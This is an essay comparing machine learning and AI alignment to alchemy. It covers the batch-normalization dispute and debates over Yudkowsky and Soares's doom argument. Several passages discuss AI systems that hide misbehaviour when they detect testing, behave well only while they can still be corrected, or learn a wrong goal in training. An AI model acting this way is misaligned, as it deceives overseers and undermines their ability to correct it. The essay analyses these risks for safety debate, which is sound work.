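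In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods matter because they speed up the work and fix immediate problems, and he admired people who could build working systems by intuition. He said the problem was teaching. Experts talked about whole models and seldom about small parts, so a newcomer saw something like magic. He asked the experts for simple experiments and simple theorems that would let other people catch up. Synced reports that LeCun agreed about teaching but doubted that simple theorems about neural networks existed. He noted that physicists have exact equations for flowing water and still cannot solve them in general.

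Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than their language suggests. Both wanted explanations, but LeCun denied that a method was suspect until it had one. He was right that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them. People improved ships, for example, for thousands of years before anyone wrote down the equations of fluid flow (Quanta Magazine, 2021). But LeCun's own examples are all devices that worked and were later explained. Alchemists also had working procedures before they had a theory, and those procedures gave them no evidence about whether they would ever make gold. A working device is good evidence that it will keep working in familiar conditions, but much weaker evidence that people will achieve something nobody has achieved yet.

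Rahimi and several colleagues followed the speech with practical proposals in 2018. According to the news article *Google AI Expert*, these included removing parts of a program one at a time to see whether it still works, and running basic checks on its results. Another report from that year, which Bownds (2018) reposted, quotes François Chollet, then at Google, on why such tests were needed. He complained that researchers relied on "folklore and magic spells". For example, they had favourite ways of choosing the learning rate, which controls how much a network's settings change after each mistake, but did not know why one was better than another.

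### Batch normalization, and an explanation that failed

Rahimi's main example in the speech was batch normalization, a technique that Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced in *Batch Normalization* (2015). A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, and each layer works on the output of the layer before. Training usually proceeds in small batches of examples. For each quantity inside the network, batch normalization takes the values from one batch, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they are spread:

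normalized value = (value − batch average) / batch standard deviation

Suppose the four examples in a batch give the values 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their average is 5 and their standard deviation is about 2.24, so the normalized values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the earlier layers change during training and the values become 12, 14, 16 and 18, the normalized values are the same. The network then stretches and shifts the normalized values using two numbers it learns.

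With batch normalization, Ioffe and Szegedy matched the accuracy of a leading image-recognition network in one fourteenth of the training steps, and other researchers soon adopted the technique widely. Ioffe and Szegedy argued that training changes all the layers at once, so each layer has to keep adapting to drifting inputs from the layers before it. They called this drift "internal covariate shift" and said that batch normalization speeds up training by reducing it.

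In his speech, Rahimi asked whether people didn't want to see evidence that batch normalization reduced this shift, or to know what the shift was. He had meant to add that the technique works amazingly well, but according to Recht, he panicked on stage and left the sentence out, which made the passage sound more dismissive than he and Recht intended.

Shibani Santurkar and three colleagues at MIT supplied the missing experiments in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They added random noise to the values immediately after normalizing them, and changed the average and spread of the noise at every step. This made each layer's inputs vary more than in a network without batch normalization. If the 2015 explanation was right, the benefit should have vanished, but the noisy networks trained almost as well as those with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than those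 with none.

The MIT group also measured the shift by checking how much changes to the earlier layers altered the correction that training would make to a later one. By this measure, batch normalization did not reliably reduce the shift and sometimes increased it. The group proposed instead that the technique smooths the landscape in which training searches for a low point, so that training can safely take larger steps. The matter is still unsettled. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019), by Greg Yang and colleagues, showed that in very deep networks of a simple kind, batch normalization makes the training signals grow out of control at the start of training, which is hard to reconcile with a general smoothing effect.

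Internal covariate shift, like phlogiston, was a mistaken explanation of a procedure that worked reliably. Smelters who thought charcoal gave phlogiston to the ore still got their metal, and engineers who thought batch normalization worked by reducing internal covariate shift still got faster training. In both cases the procedure's success seemed to confirm the explanation, although the procedure would have worked just as well if the explanation were wrong.

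The likeness does not go much further. Phlogiston connected several processes, whereas internal covariate shift explained one technique, so researchers lost little by giving it up. The mistake also lasted about three years, compared with most of a century for phlogiston. Lavoisier needed new evidence about gases to make his case, while the MIT group could alter internal covariate shift directly in the network. But Lavoisier had a better explanation to offer, and nobody has yet found one for batch normalization that satisfies everyone.

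Basil Valentine's antimony medicine is a closer match than phlogiston. Valentine was also wrong about why his recipe worked, and Principe found the real reason by changing one thing at a time, as the MIT group did. Principe's test, however, came about four centuries after Valentine's recipe.

### Experiments and measurements

Alchemists found it hard to repeat one another's work because nobody knew everything that was in their mixtures. Machine-learning researchers can repeat work much more easily when the program and data are public, because they can copy both exactly. For example, Rahimi's speech cited a run that failed after a change in how the software rounded numbers, to show how fragile training can be. A colleague traced the failure to a setting of 0.999 that had become exactly 1, which made the program divide by zero. Recht published the correction within about a week and admitted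 that this was an ordinary bug. He kept two other examples, in which adding the same numbers in a different order had led training to a very different result.

It seems fair to say that machine-learning researchers have much better means of experiment than chymists had, but have not always used them. Starkey tested his conjectures with far worse equipment than a graduate student has today. Samuel Duclos, who criticised Boyle for repeating his trials too seldom, would have disapproved of the habits that Recht and Chollet complained about.

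Measurements in machine learning are abundant and precise, but they can mislead when they leave out something that matters, as van Helmont's measurements of his willow did. Recht gives the example of gradient descent, which trains most networks by repeatedly moving every setting a little in the direction that reduces the error. Engineers adjust a network's design until gradient descent can train it. A faster training method tried on the same network may then do worse on new examples, making gradient descent look as if it had some special power to learn. But the comparison partly reflects years of earlier adjustments, which appear nowhere in the results.

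### Theory and terms

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) accept much of Rahimi's criticism in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. People still train networks by methods found largely through trial and error, and theory plays little part in daily practice. But they argue that a theory is now emerging, which they call "learning mechanics" because it would describe training much as physics describes motion. Their evidence includes simplified networks that mathematicians can solve completely, simple laws for the behaviour of large networks, and patterns that recur across different designs. They also point out that researchers can record every setting in a network, every signal that passes through it and every correction that training makes. No alchemist had that advantage, and even Black had to infer most of his fixed air from missing weight. In their view, the difficulty is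 complexity. However, they work on the theory they are forecasting, and researchers with a complete record still have to work out which quantities to look at, just as chemists had good balances long before one of them thought of weighing the air.

Some of the laws already make useful predictions. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it estimated the model's final error on a set of computer code by extrapolating from much smaller models, some of which had used ten thousand times less computing power. The company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the estimate was accurate, although some of the model's abilities remained hard to predict. Like Geoffroy's table of affinities, such a law predicts how a certain kind of trial will turn out without explaining why. Deep learning therefore has some shared, tested rules, and was never quite as short of them as the gold-makers were. But these rules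 predict the size of a system's error, which falls far short of predicting what the system will do.

Machine learning's technical terms are clearer than the alchemists' were. A reader of Ripley could not be sure whether "sericon" was a lead oxide or an antimony ore. The meaning of "batch normalization" can be checked in the code, which specifies every step. Terms for explanations and aims are much less precise. There was no agreed measure of "internal covariate shift", so the MIT group had to devise its own before it could test the idea. Soares has made a similar complaint about the various uses of "alignment".

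Loose wording has misled people about AI before. Dreyfus noted that in 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon announced a program that "plays chess", which was true if playing meant making legal moves. In 1959 the philosopher Michael Scriven asserted that machines could play a good game.

### What AI developers disclose

Machine learning has moved back towards the alchemists' habit of secrecy, at least for the largest commercial models. In the same report that described the successful prediction, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and design, the computing power used to train it, the data and the training method, citing competition and safety. Readers could see on the company's own graph that the prediction had come true, but they could not repeat it.

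More recent evidence suggests that this was no exception. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores AI companies out of 100 for what they make public about their main models. The average score in the December 2025 edition was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, though part of the fall may reflect stricter criteria and a different set of companies. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they had used, and the effects of their models after release. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

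A company that hides how it made a model still sells access to it, so outsiders can test what the model does, which nobody could do with the alchemists' philosophers' stone. Some developers also let anyone download the finished settings of their models. This allows much closer study, though the settings alone do not reveal the training data or the failed attempts.

Outsiders can check a product more easily than an explanation of why it works. Google published batch normalization in 2015 in enough detail for anyone to build it, so a university group could test the reasons for its success three years later. If a company today has a technique that is just as effective and just as poorly understood by its engineers, outside researchers may not know it exists.

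## The argument that an immature field cannot solve alignment

Ali Rahimi called machine learning alchemy because its methods worked and few people could explain why. Yudkowsky and Soares use the word for a worse situation, in which people have many plans for aligning a superintelligence and none of the plans will work. Their argument, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has four premises:

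1. In an immature field, every plan for solving a hard problem can fail, however many plans there are.
2. Alignment is an immature field.
3. Fields of engineering usually mature by trial and error.
4. With superintelligence, a failed trial may kill everyone, which would leave nobody to learn from it.

They conclude that AI companies are in no position to build a superintelligence that people would survive. The history of chemistry can test the claims about how fields fail and mature, but it can't show whether alignment is such a field or whether a failed trial would be fatal.

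### Why many plans can fail together

Having six AI safety plans helps less if they all depend on the same assumption. Suppose each plan has a 20 per cent chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74 per cent. Now suppose instead that all six depend on one assumption, which has a 20 per cent chance of being true, and that any of them would work if it is. The chance that at least one succeeds is then only 20 per cent, and a seventh plan of the same kind would not raise it. The alchemists' plans for making gold shared an assumption in this way, since they all required that heat and the right ingredients could turn one metal into another.

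The argument applies to AI only if the plans for alignment also share a doubtful assumption. The supplement sorts them into measuring the AI and watching for trouble, hoping the problem is easy, and having AIs do the hard parts. The most likely shared assumption is that an AI which behaves well while people can still correct it will keep behaving well when they can't. Some plans depend on this more than others. A company that only tests behaviour relies on it completely, while one that could read an AI's internal workings might discover that it was false. The plans therefore probably have less in common than the recipes for gold did, but more than six independent plans would.

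As evidence that alignment is immature, *Alignment's phlogiston* cites the researcher John Wentworth's view that experts in the field share a "fundamental confusion". The post contrasts them with archaeologists, who cannot experiment as physicists do but agree on how to study their subject. But agreement is a poor test of maturity, since most chemists of 1760 agreed on phlogiston and were wrong about burning. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a better test, which is whether experts have theories of exactly what changes inside an AI as it becomes smarter and are comparing those theories with data. Nobody has such a theory, and most of the critics discussed below argue that developers can manage without one.

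The supplement illustrates the danger with OceanGate, a company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a carbon-fibre submersible. The submersible had sensors that were supposed to warn of damage to the hull. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the instruments recorded a permanent change in the hull's strain. The company kept diving, and in June 2023 the vessel imploded, killing everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares say the readings were useless because OceanGate had no theory of which ones were dangerous.

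Yudkowsky and Soares also recount that in January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, warned that repeated dives could damage the hull and that it might fail within milliseconds, too fast for monitoring to help. OceanGate fired him. They say that experts in this field could guess the technical problems in advance, so the case mainly shows a company ignoring people who understood the risk. It supports their worry about how AI companies treat warnings better than it supports their claim about immature fields.

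### Three obstacles in Soares's essay

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares explains why he doubts that alignment can mature in time even if people try. He predicts that anyone who learned in detail how a large language model works would find a mess of coincidences and hacks. Tidying it up might show how to aim the system at a chosen goal, but it would also remove errors that hold the system back. He guesses that the capability gains would come first, so alignment would always lag behind.

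Chemical knowledge brought power before safety in at least one case, but not always. Research on potassium chlorate gave the French a stronger gunpowder before anyone knew how to make it safely. Research on gases, however, explained burning long before it gave anyone a more powerful weapon.

A commenter under Soares's essay objects that capability can also help with control, and gives the Wright brothers as an example. The commenter says the brothers spent most of their effort on making better gliders, collected their own aerodynamic data when they found that much of the published data was wrong, and solved steering quickly once they had a glider good enough to practise on. Others say the brothers succeeded because they solved steering before they added an engine. The commenter's account is a good reason to think that nobody can finish the theory of alignment without capable systems to study.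 However, the Wrights could risk crashing because a badly steered glider endangered only its pilot.

Soares's second obstacle is that officials could not tell real solutions from false ones. He imagines one company telling them that its AI rarely says bad words, another that its AI has not yet shown any ability to deceive in tests, and a third that it will arrange its AIs in a bureaucracy and have them solve alignment. The correct answer may be that nobody understands these systems well enough to proceed, but no applicant for a licence has a reason to give it. He thinks officials might be able to tell the difference if several teams had first shown real understanding. A team could do this by hand-writing small programs that do what trained networks do, or by predicting strange failures before anyone had seen them.

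The academy at Bordeaux was in much the same position in 1747, when it gave its prize to a wrong explanation of why calxes gain weight. But a ruler who hired a gold-maker didn't need a theory of metals to catch a cheat, because an assayer could test the gold. Officials would have no comparable test for superintelligence, because the decisive test is to build it and see what it does. Even an assay can mislead if the person being tested prepares for it. The gold-makers who hid real gold in their crucibles produced metal that would have passed. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly fear that an AI system that detects people are testing it may hide the behaviour they are looking for.

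The third obstacle is that theories often fail when first used in new conditions. Soares asks the reader to imagine testing Bob for the post of dictator by making him mock-dictator of his town. Bob may behave well there because the townspeople can still beat him up or take away the job, so his good behaviour is little evidence of what he would do with an army. Soares adds that Newton's mechanics passed a huge number of tests but would still give wrong predictions for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. Geoffroy's table of affinities similarly failed when chemists warmed their materials. They learned about the effect of heat when reactions did not go as the table predicted, and at worst they spoiled a sample.

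### The alchemists of 1100

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no plan for making gold in 1100 would have worked. They explain this by saying that someone in an immature field "doesn't have a chance". Historians' work on alchemy affects this part of the argument in two ways.

Skill and honest experiment were not enough to make gold, which weakens one reply to the argument that an immature field cannot solve alignment. If alchemists had failed because they were careless or lost in mysticism, AI researchers could say that they are neither, and that the comparison does not apply. But Starkey tested even his divine revelations, and Dufay and Hellot were among the best chemists in Paris, yet none of them made gold. This evidence comes mostly from the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries, so we can infer little from it about how good the alchemists of 1100 were. That hardly matters here, because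 the failure of chemists with five or six more centuries of technique is stronger support for the argument.

The same research weakens the claim that people in an immature field have no chance. Basil Valentine made a harmless medicine even though his theory of what was in it was wrong. Alchemists learned to make strong acids and to extract alcohol from wine, and Böttger helped work out how to make hard porcelain. All of them lacked a sound theory of matter, but they succeeded where their methods could produce the result and they could recognise it.

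Rabies, the supplement's other example, also shows that a field can solve a deadly problem while its theory is missing a central piece, provided that it can run the trials. Physicians who believed in the four humours could not cure rabies, but Louis Pasteur began vaccinating people after bites in 1885, before anyone had identified a virus. He had a good general theory, that microbes cause disease, and he could test his vaccine on animals.

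### How lead becomes gold

The example of gold is also flawed because even a mature chemistry could not have made gold from lead. Every operation open to an alchemist, whether with fire or acid, rearranges the outer electrons of atoms. An atom is lead because it has 82 protons in its nucleus, while a gold atom has 79. As the Wigner Research Centre explains, only nuclear reactions, at much higher energies, can change what a nucleus is made of. A chemical reaction typically involves a few electronvolts (a unit of energy) per atom, while pulling one proton out of a lead nucleus takes about eight million.

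Physicists have been able to produce such energies since the twentieth century. *Alchemy by pure light* (Jowett, 2025) reports that Harvard researchers made gold in 1940 by bombarding mercury with fast neutrons. Between 2002 and 2004, physicists observed lead turning into gold at another accelerator at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva (Gibney, 2025).

In 2025 CERN announced that it had measured lead turning into gold by a new route, in the Large Hadron Collider. *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC* describes the process. Two beams of lead nuclei travel in opposite directions at 99.999993 per cent of the speed of light. Most nuclei that come close to each other miss. At that speed, the strong electric field around each nucleus flattens into a thin pancake, and a nucleus passing through it receives a brief pulse of light. The pulse can make the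 nucleus oscillate so violently that it throws out a few protons and neutrons. Losing one proton turns lead into thallium, losing two turns it into mercury, and losing three turns it into gold.

The team working on ALICE, one of the collider's experiments, detected the gold indirectly by counting the protons and neutrons that flew off. *Proton emission in ultraperipheral Pb-Pb collisions at √sNN=5.02 TeV* (2024) uses the rate of three-proton events to approximate the rate of gold production. By this estimate, collisions at ALICE make up to 89,000 gold nuclei a second. At that rate, making a gram would take about a billion years. All the collider's experiments together made about 86 billion gold nuclei between 2015 and 2018, with a total mass of 29 trillionths of a gram.

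The gold also differed from the natural gold that alchemists wanted. Natural gold has 118 neutrons, so a lead nucleus would have to lose eight neutrons as well as three protons to become it, which rarely happens. Jowett says most of the gold was in unstable forms that last about a minute, but these broke up within milliseconds when they struck the machine. The purified lead that CERN uses costs more by weight than gold.

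Yudkowsky and Soares credit such feats to "experts in the mature field of chemistry" who use atomic physics. But chemistry matured well before anyone could perform them, and its main contribution was the knowledge that chemical methods would not work. A chemist in 1900 had sound formulas and a periodic table, but would have failed with six plans as surely as the alchemists did. The example therefore can't show that immaturity caused the failure, because chemical methods could not have achieved the goal at any stage of the field.

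The history of chemistry contains a better example for their purpose. Before the 1770s, chemists had several explanations of why a metal gains weight when it turns to calx. All of them failed because nobody had measured what the metal took from the air. Chemists could have solved this problem with the methods of the time, yet competent people missed the answer for more than a century. Measuring the air finally solved it, which shows that an immature field may need a new measurement rather than another explanation of the same evidence.

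### Is alignment like making gold?

If alignment is like making gold, researchers cannot solve it with present methods, however skilled they are, and need a different science. But they may be able to solve it through patient trial and error, before they fully understand why the solution works, if it is more like Valentine's medicine or Böttger's porcelain.

Alchemists couldn't make gold because chemical reactions don't change nuclei. Nobody has found a comparable fact about neural networks that would make it impossible to align them by training. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to have found one, since they think a century of work with unlimited retries would probably be enough to solve alignment. In their view, alignment is more like the problem of the calx, which could be solved but required knowledge that nobody yet had.

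AI developers can also point to partial successes, such as chatbots that are much more obedient and polite than earlier ones. Alchemists never made even a little gold, but they did have misleading partial successes, such as brass, which looked like a step towards gold. A polite chatbot might be an early stage of an aligned superintelligence, or it might resemble one only in the ways people have checked.

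An experiment with a computer game shows how this can happen. *IABIED Book Review*, a LessWrong post on the arguments for and against the book, describes how researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and usually missed it. Going to the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward throughout training, so the researchers could not tell from the AI's score which one it had learned. Their simple remedy was to place the coin at random during training, which helps the AI learn the intended goal.

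The coin experiment supports both sides. It confirms that good behaviour in training can hide the wrong goal, and that ordinary methods can correct the fault once somebody knows where to look. When the AI missed the coin, the researchers could see the failure and try again. On this evidence, alignment looks more solvable than gold-making was, but only by methods that depend on people surviving the failures.

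### Keeping an army loyal

*IABIED* (2025), a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the blog Bayesian Investor, rejects the comparison with alchemy. It sees no pattern of consistent failure in AI safety. It instead compares the work to building an army that will not stage a coup. Commanders have plenty of tests which suggest that soldiers will usually obey the civilian government, and it is no mystery why soldiers sometimes don't. The hard part is finding out whether the training will still work in untested circumstances.

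The review also expresses doubt that Yudkowsky and Soares can judge how far the field has to go. The economist Robin Hanson once asked researchers at an AI conference how much of the distance to human-level AI their field had covered in twenty years. They said 5 to 10 per cent, which implied at least another century. Meanwhile, neural-network researchers, who mostly met at a different conference, were noticing that their own progress had begun to speed up. Hanson's estimate may have been right for the research he asked about, but other researchers came close to human-level AI using a different approach. The review suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares are making the same mistake about alignment. It gives a probability of about 75 per cent that researchers already have the ideas they need to reach moderately superhuman AI safely.

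One reply is that the army comparison assumes the alignment problem is already solved. People more or less know how to keep soldiers loyal because soldiers are human. Soldiers have families and pensions, they can't easily act without one another, and their officers understand how they think because they are human too. The question is whether anyone can produce that kind of loyalty in an AI. Doing so would solve alignment, or a large part of it.

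This charge is only partly fair. The review claims that disobedience is a familiar kind of problem, with known causes and uncertain odds. It does not claim that armies are always loyal, and coups do happen. But the review still assumes that people understand why AIs disobey as well as they understand why soldiers do, and it offers little evidence for that.

The two sides are closer than the dispute over alchemy suggests. Soares's story about Bob is also about whether good conduct under supervision predicts good conduct with real power. The review identifies the same main difficulty and argues that better prediction and better tools for looking inside AIs should overcome it. Both sides also consider the risks of building a superintelligence without help from more advanced AI unacceptably high. A country can recover from a coup and reform its army, so the comparison does not refute the premise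 about fatal trials.

### Arguing by analogy

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticize Yudkowsky and Soares for using parables in place of evidence. The three run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They say the chapter meant to show why AIs would have alien goals contains about 800 words of dialogue between two imaginary aliens, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, and almost no research. They also say the theory makes no testable predictions about today's systems.

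S.K., writing on LessWrong in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, answers that the metaphors are an unfortunate habit that makes the book less persuasive but doesn't make it wrong. S.K. restates the main claims chapter by chapter in a few sentences, without parables. That is a reasonable reply to a complaint about style, but the restated claims still need evidence.

The story of the alchemists is enough to establish the premise that many plans can fail together, since one true example shows that this can happen. But no number of analogies to alchemists, submarines or humoral physicians can show that alignment is in that position. Kraus makes a similar point about the book's comparison with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares note that nuclear weapons cannot copy or improve themselves, which makes AI look worse. Kraus replies that nuclear weapons descended from lethal explosives,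 whereas AI has so far descended mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants. Both comparisons are accurate, but neither settles anything about superintelligence.

Barnett and colleagues mainly object to the idea of a sharp line between AIs that people can safely test and AIs that could kill everyone. They also argue by analogy, comparing future AIs to Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which could not take over the world. They argue that AIs will pass through a long middle stage of this kind, in which developers will be able to notice problems and fix them, as car and aircraft makers did. They point out that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released each version, found its faults and patched them, without anyone first having to discover a "solution to alignment".

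Kraus also thinks the book gives no good reason to expect a clean break. If AI advances gradually, the last safe test will resemble the first dangerous situation more closely, and its results will be a better guide. That weakens the argument considerably but doesn't remove the problem. At some point an AI will for the first time be able to defeat the people trying to correct it, and nobody will have seen how an AI behaves when it has that option. S.K. adds that present systems could not survive on their own, so their failure to rebel is weak evidence about systems that could.

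When an AI behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares say that its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues think this sort of reply makes their theory untestable. By the same reasoning, they remark, a colleague who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone. Lavoisier's German opponents did make their theory untestable in 1792, when they explained away in advance any oxygen that dried mercury calx might give off. Yudkowsky and Soares are not quite as bad, because they give a specific reason to discount friendly talk, which is that training rewarded it, and tools that could read an AI's goals directly would test their claim. But until such tools exist, almost any behaviour is compatible with their theory, so their confidence is hard to justify.

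### Whether alignment is already becoming chemistry

Guzey accepts that alignment was once alchemy but thinks it has begun to change. He dates alchemy's change into chemistry to about 1700, when better equipment and an interest in the properties of materials replaced mystical goals. That is roughly when French writers separated the names "alchemy" and "chemistry". But chemists could not explain burning for most of another century, and many in Paris were still trying to make gold. If alignment had reached the equivalent of 1700, it would have a more respectable name but would still be a long way from explaining what it studies.

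His main evidence is *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, a 2022 paper by Collin Burns and colleagues. They wanted to find out what a language model internally represents as true, which may differ from its output, without relying on people to supply the right answers. This matters because people may be unable to check the answers of an AI more capable than they are. The method gives a model both possible answers to a yes-or-no question and records the network's internal activity for each. It then searches that activity for a signal that marks one answer as probably false whenever it marks the other as probably true. Guzey called the paper a proof of concept and the first alignment paper that struck him as legitimate.

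The weakness is that any yes-or-no feature of a question, not just truth, can produce a signal that takes opposite values for the two answers. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved this mathematically and then showed that it mattered in practice. When they added one of two irrelevant words to the end of film reviews, the method often detected which word they had added instead of whether the review was favourable. So the method can find something prominent in the network other than the network's representation of what is true, and its user has no sure way to tell the difference without already knowing the answers.

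This removes most of the support that the 2022 result gave to Guzey's claim, though he had hedged it. He wrote that the method probably would not solve alignment, that he did not know whether the field was turning into chemistry, and that it might remain alchemy for months or years. One failed method also doesn't show that the field has stopped making progress. Other researchers found the fault within about a year, using public models, whereas nobody explained Valentine's recipe for four centuries.

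Guzey's advice to newcomers is harder to defend. He tells them to discard the history and stop reading the literature because he thinks most past work on alignment is probably irrelevant, as most alchemy was to chemistry. Lavoisier did the opposite in 1773, when he found his subject by reviewing earlier work to see what others had neglected.

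## Whether conceptual breakthroughs in machine learning can be scheduled

If alignment lacks a central idea, as the theory of burning did before chemists measured the air, the practical question is whether more people and money would bring that idea sooner. The philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre argued that nobody can predict the content of new knowledge. Someone can accept this and still think that a large search will find the next idea sooner than a small one.

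### Popper's argument and MacIntyre's wheel

Popper was arguing against thinkers such as Marx, who believed they had found laws that fix the course of history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument in five steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
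3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So the search for laws of history is misguided.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Popper reasoned informally that people who knew today what they will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. He admitted that this was not a proof, but claimed to have a formal one. Its conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, is that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. An AI that forecasts its own research would therefore face the same limit as a person. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation because he could not allow for farming methods that nobody had yet invented.

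MacIntyre argued in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) that social scientists cannot explain things as natural scientists do, because what they study is not predictable enough. In *After Virtue* (1981) he illustrated Popper's point with a story set in the Stone Age. A man predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When his companion asks what a wheel is, the man describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that he has just invented it, so there is nothing left to predict.

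The forecaster got into difficulty because he described the wheel itself. He could have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads, which describes the problem but not the solution. Mathematicians knew exactly what a proof of Fermat's last theorem would have to prove for more than 350 years before any of them had one. "A way to make a superintelligence pursue what its developers intend" also describes a problem without its solution, so people can sensibly discuss when someone might find one.

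A description of a future breakthrough can be wrong. A chemist in 1760 might have predicted that somebody would soon explain how a metal gets heavier by losing phlogiston. Nobody did, because metals do not lose phlogiston. A conceptual breakthrough can change the question, so a forecast made in the old terms may never come true even if the field makes the progress the forecaster hoped for.

Neither argument shows that effort is useless. As McDonough notes, Popper conceded that economists can sometimes predict what will happen under stated conditions. The claim that an idea will probably come sooner if ten times as many people look for it is also a conditional prediction, and whether it is true depends on the field.

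According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper opposed large-scale plans for society because the planners would need knowledge they could not yet have. He preferred to pursue one specific goal at a time, watch for unintended effects and correct them. Most research programmes can work this way, but it would be a poor way to build superintelligence if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the first serious error could kill everyone.

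Karl Popper distinguished laws from trends. A law of nature holds everywhere, but a trend may stop or reverse when the conditions that produced it change. If a field has produced a new idea every few years, there is some reason to expect another, but no law guarantees it.

### A model of waiting for a breakthrough

A simple model shows how much effort could matter even if nobody can predict an idea or its date. Suppose that a breakthrough is equally likely to arrive at any moment, and that the average wait is 50 years. This is the plumbers' calculation with time running continuously instead of in days. The chance that the breakthrough comes within *t* years is:

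1 − e^(−*t*/50), where e is about 2.718

If breakthroughs arrive at random, at a constant rate with an average wait of 50 years, the chance of at least one within 20 years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 per cent. If extra effort makes them arrive ten times as often, the average wait falls to five years and the chance rises to 1 − e^(−4), or 98 per cent.

Now suppose that the field needs three breakthroughs in sequence, and that nobody can start looking for the next until the last one has arrived. The chance that all three arrive in time is:

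1 − e^(−*x*)(1 + *x* + *x*²/2)

Here *x* is the expected number of breakthroughs in the period, which is 0.4 at the original rate and 4 at the faster one. The chance of getting all three within 20 years is 0.8 per cent at the original rate and 76 per cent at the faster one.

In this model, a tenfold increase in the rate of new ideas turns a hopeless project into one with a fairly good chance of success, even though nobody knows what the ideas will be or when they will come. The figures are made up. The answer depends heavily on how many ideas the field of alignment still needs, and nobody knows that number or the average wait for each idea.

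Ten times the effort may also raise the rate of breakthroughs by much less than ten times. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) calculates that doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If the rate of breakthroughs rises only with the square root of effort, a tenfold increase in the rate requires a hundred times the effort. Still, chip-makers published timetables for their improvements and roughly kept to them for decades, so an industry can schedule improvements in technique if it spends enough.

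The model's weakest assumption is that the idea can always be found. While a necessary instrument is missing, as it was for the theory of burning in 1700, the rate of discovery is zero no matter how many people are looking.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that something indispensable is missing and will stay missing for the next 20 years. The chance of a breakthrough in that time then falls from 33 to 16 per cent at the original rate, and from 98 to 49 per cent at the faster one. Adding more researchers cannot raise the chance above 50 per cent. Some of the money would be better spent on new instruments, although it is hard to know in advance which ones will matter, as it was with Hales's trough.

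A large search that fails is at least evidence that something needed for success is missing. Twenty years without success at the original rate raises the chance of this only from 50 to 60 per cent, but at the faster rate the chance rises to 98 per cent, because such an intense search would almost certainly have succeeded if it could.

People disagree about what alignment might be missing. If it lacks a tool for reading the goals inside a neural network, researchers can try to build one now. But if it lacks the chance to observe a superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, researchers will get the most important evidence only when the danger arrives.

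### How long other fields took

One could try to estimate the wait for a conceptual breakthrough from other fields. The table gives three cases in which people had something that worked, or seemed to, well before they had a good theory of it.

| Field | Practice | Theory | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engines | Thomas Newcomen builds an engine to pump water out of a mine, 1712 | Sadi Carnot publishes a theory of how much work an engine can get from heat, 1824 | 112 |
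| Flight | The Wright brothers fly a powered aeroplane, 1903 | Ludwig Prandtl publishes his theory of how a wing produces lift, 1918 | 15 |
| Cryptography | Giovan Battista Bellaso publishes a cipher based on a repeated keyword, 1553 | Claude Shannon publishes a mathematical theory of secrecy, 1949 | 396 |

These intervals depend on which events one picks. Carnot was right that the efficiency of an ideal engine depends only on the temperatures it works between, but he still believed in Lavoisier's caloric. Rudolf Clausius gave the theory a sound basis without caloric in 1850, and counting to that date makes the interval 138 years. The choice matters even more for flight. If the theory is dated to 1902, when Martin Kutta published a formula for the lift of a curved wing, it came a year before the aeroplane.

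Some theory preceded both the steam engine and the aeroplane, which were among LeCun's examples of devices that came before their theory. Newcomen's engine used the pressure of the atmosphere, which scientists had understood since the 1640s. In 1799 George Cayley sketched the basic idea of an aeroplane, with fixed wings for lift and a separate means of propulsion. It took another 104 years to build one that could carry a person under its own power, partly because nobody had a light enough engine.

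Even the people closest to a discovery can be badly wrong about when it will come. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later, and he said he had distrusted his own predictions ever since.

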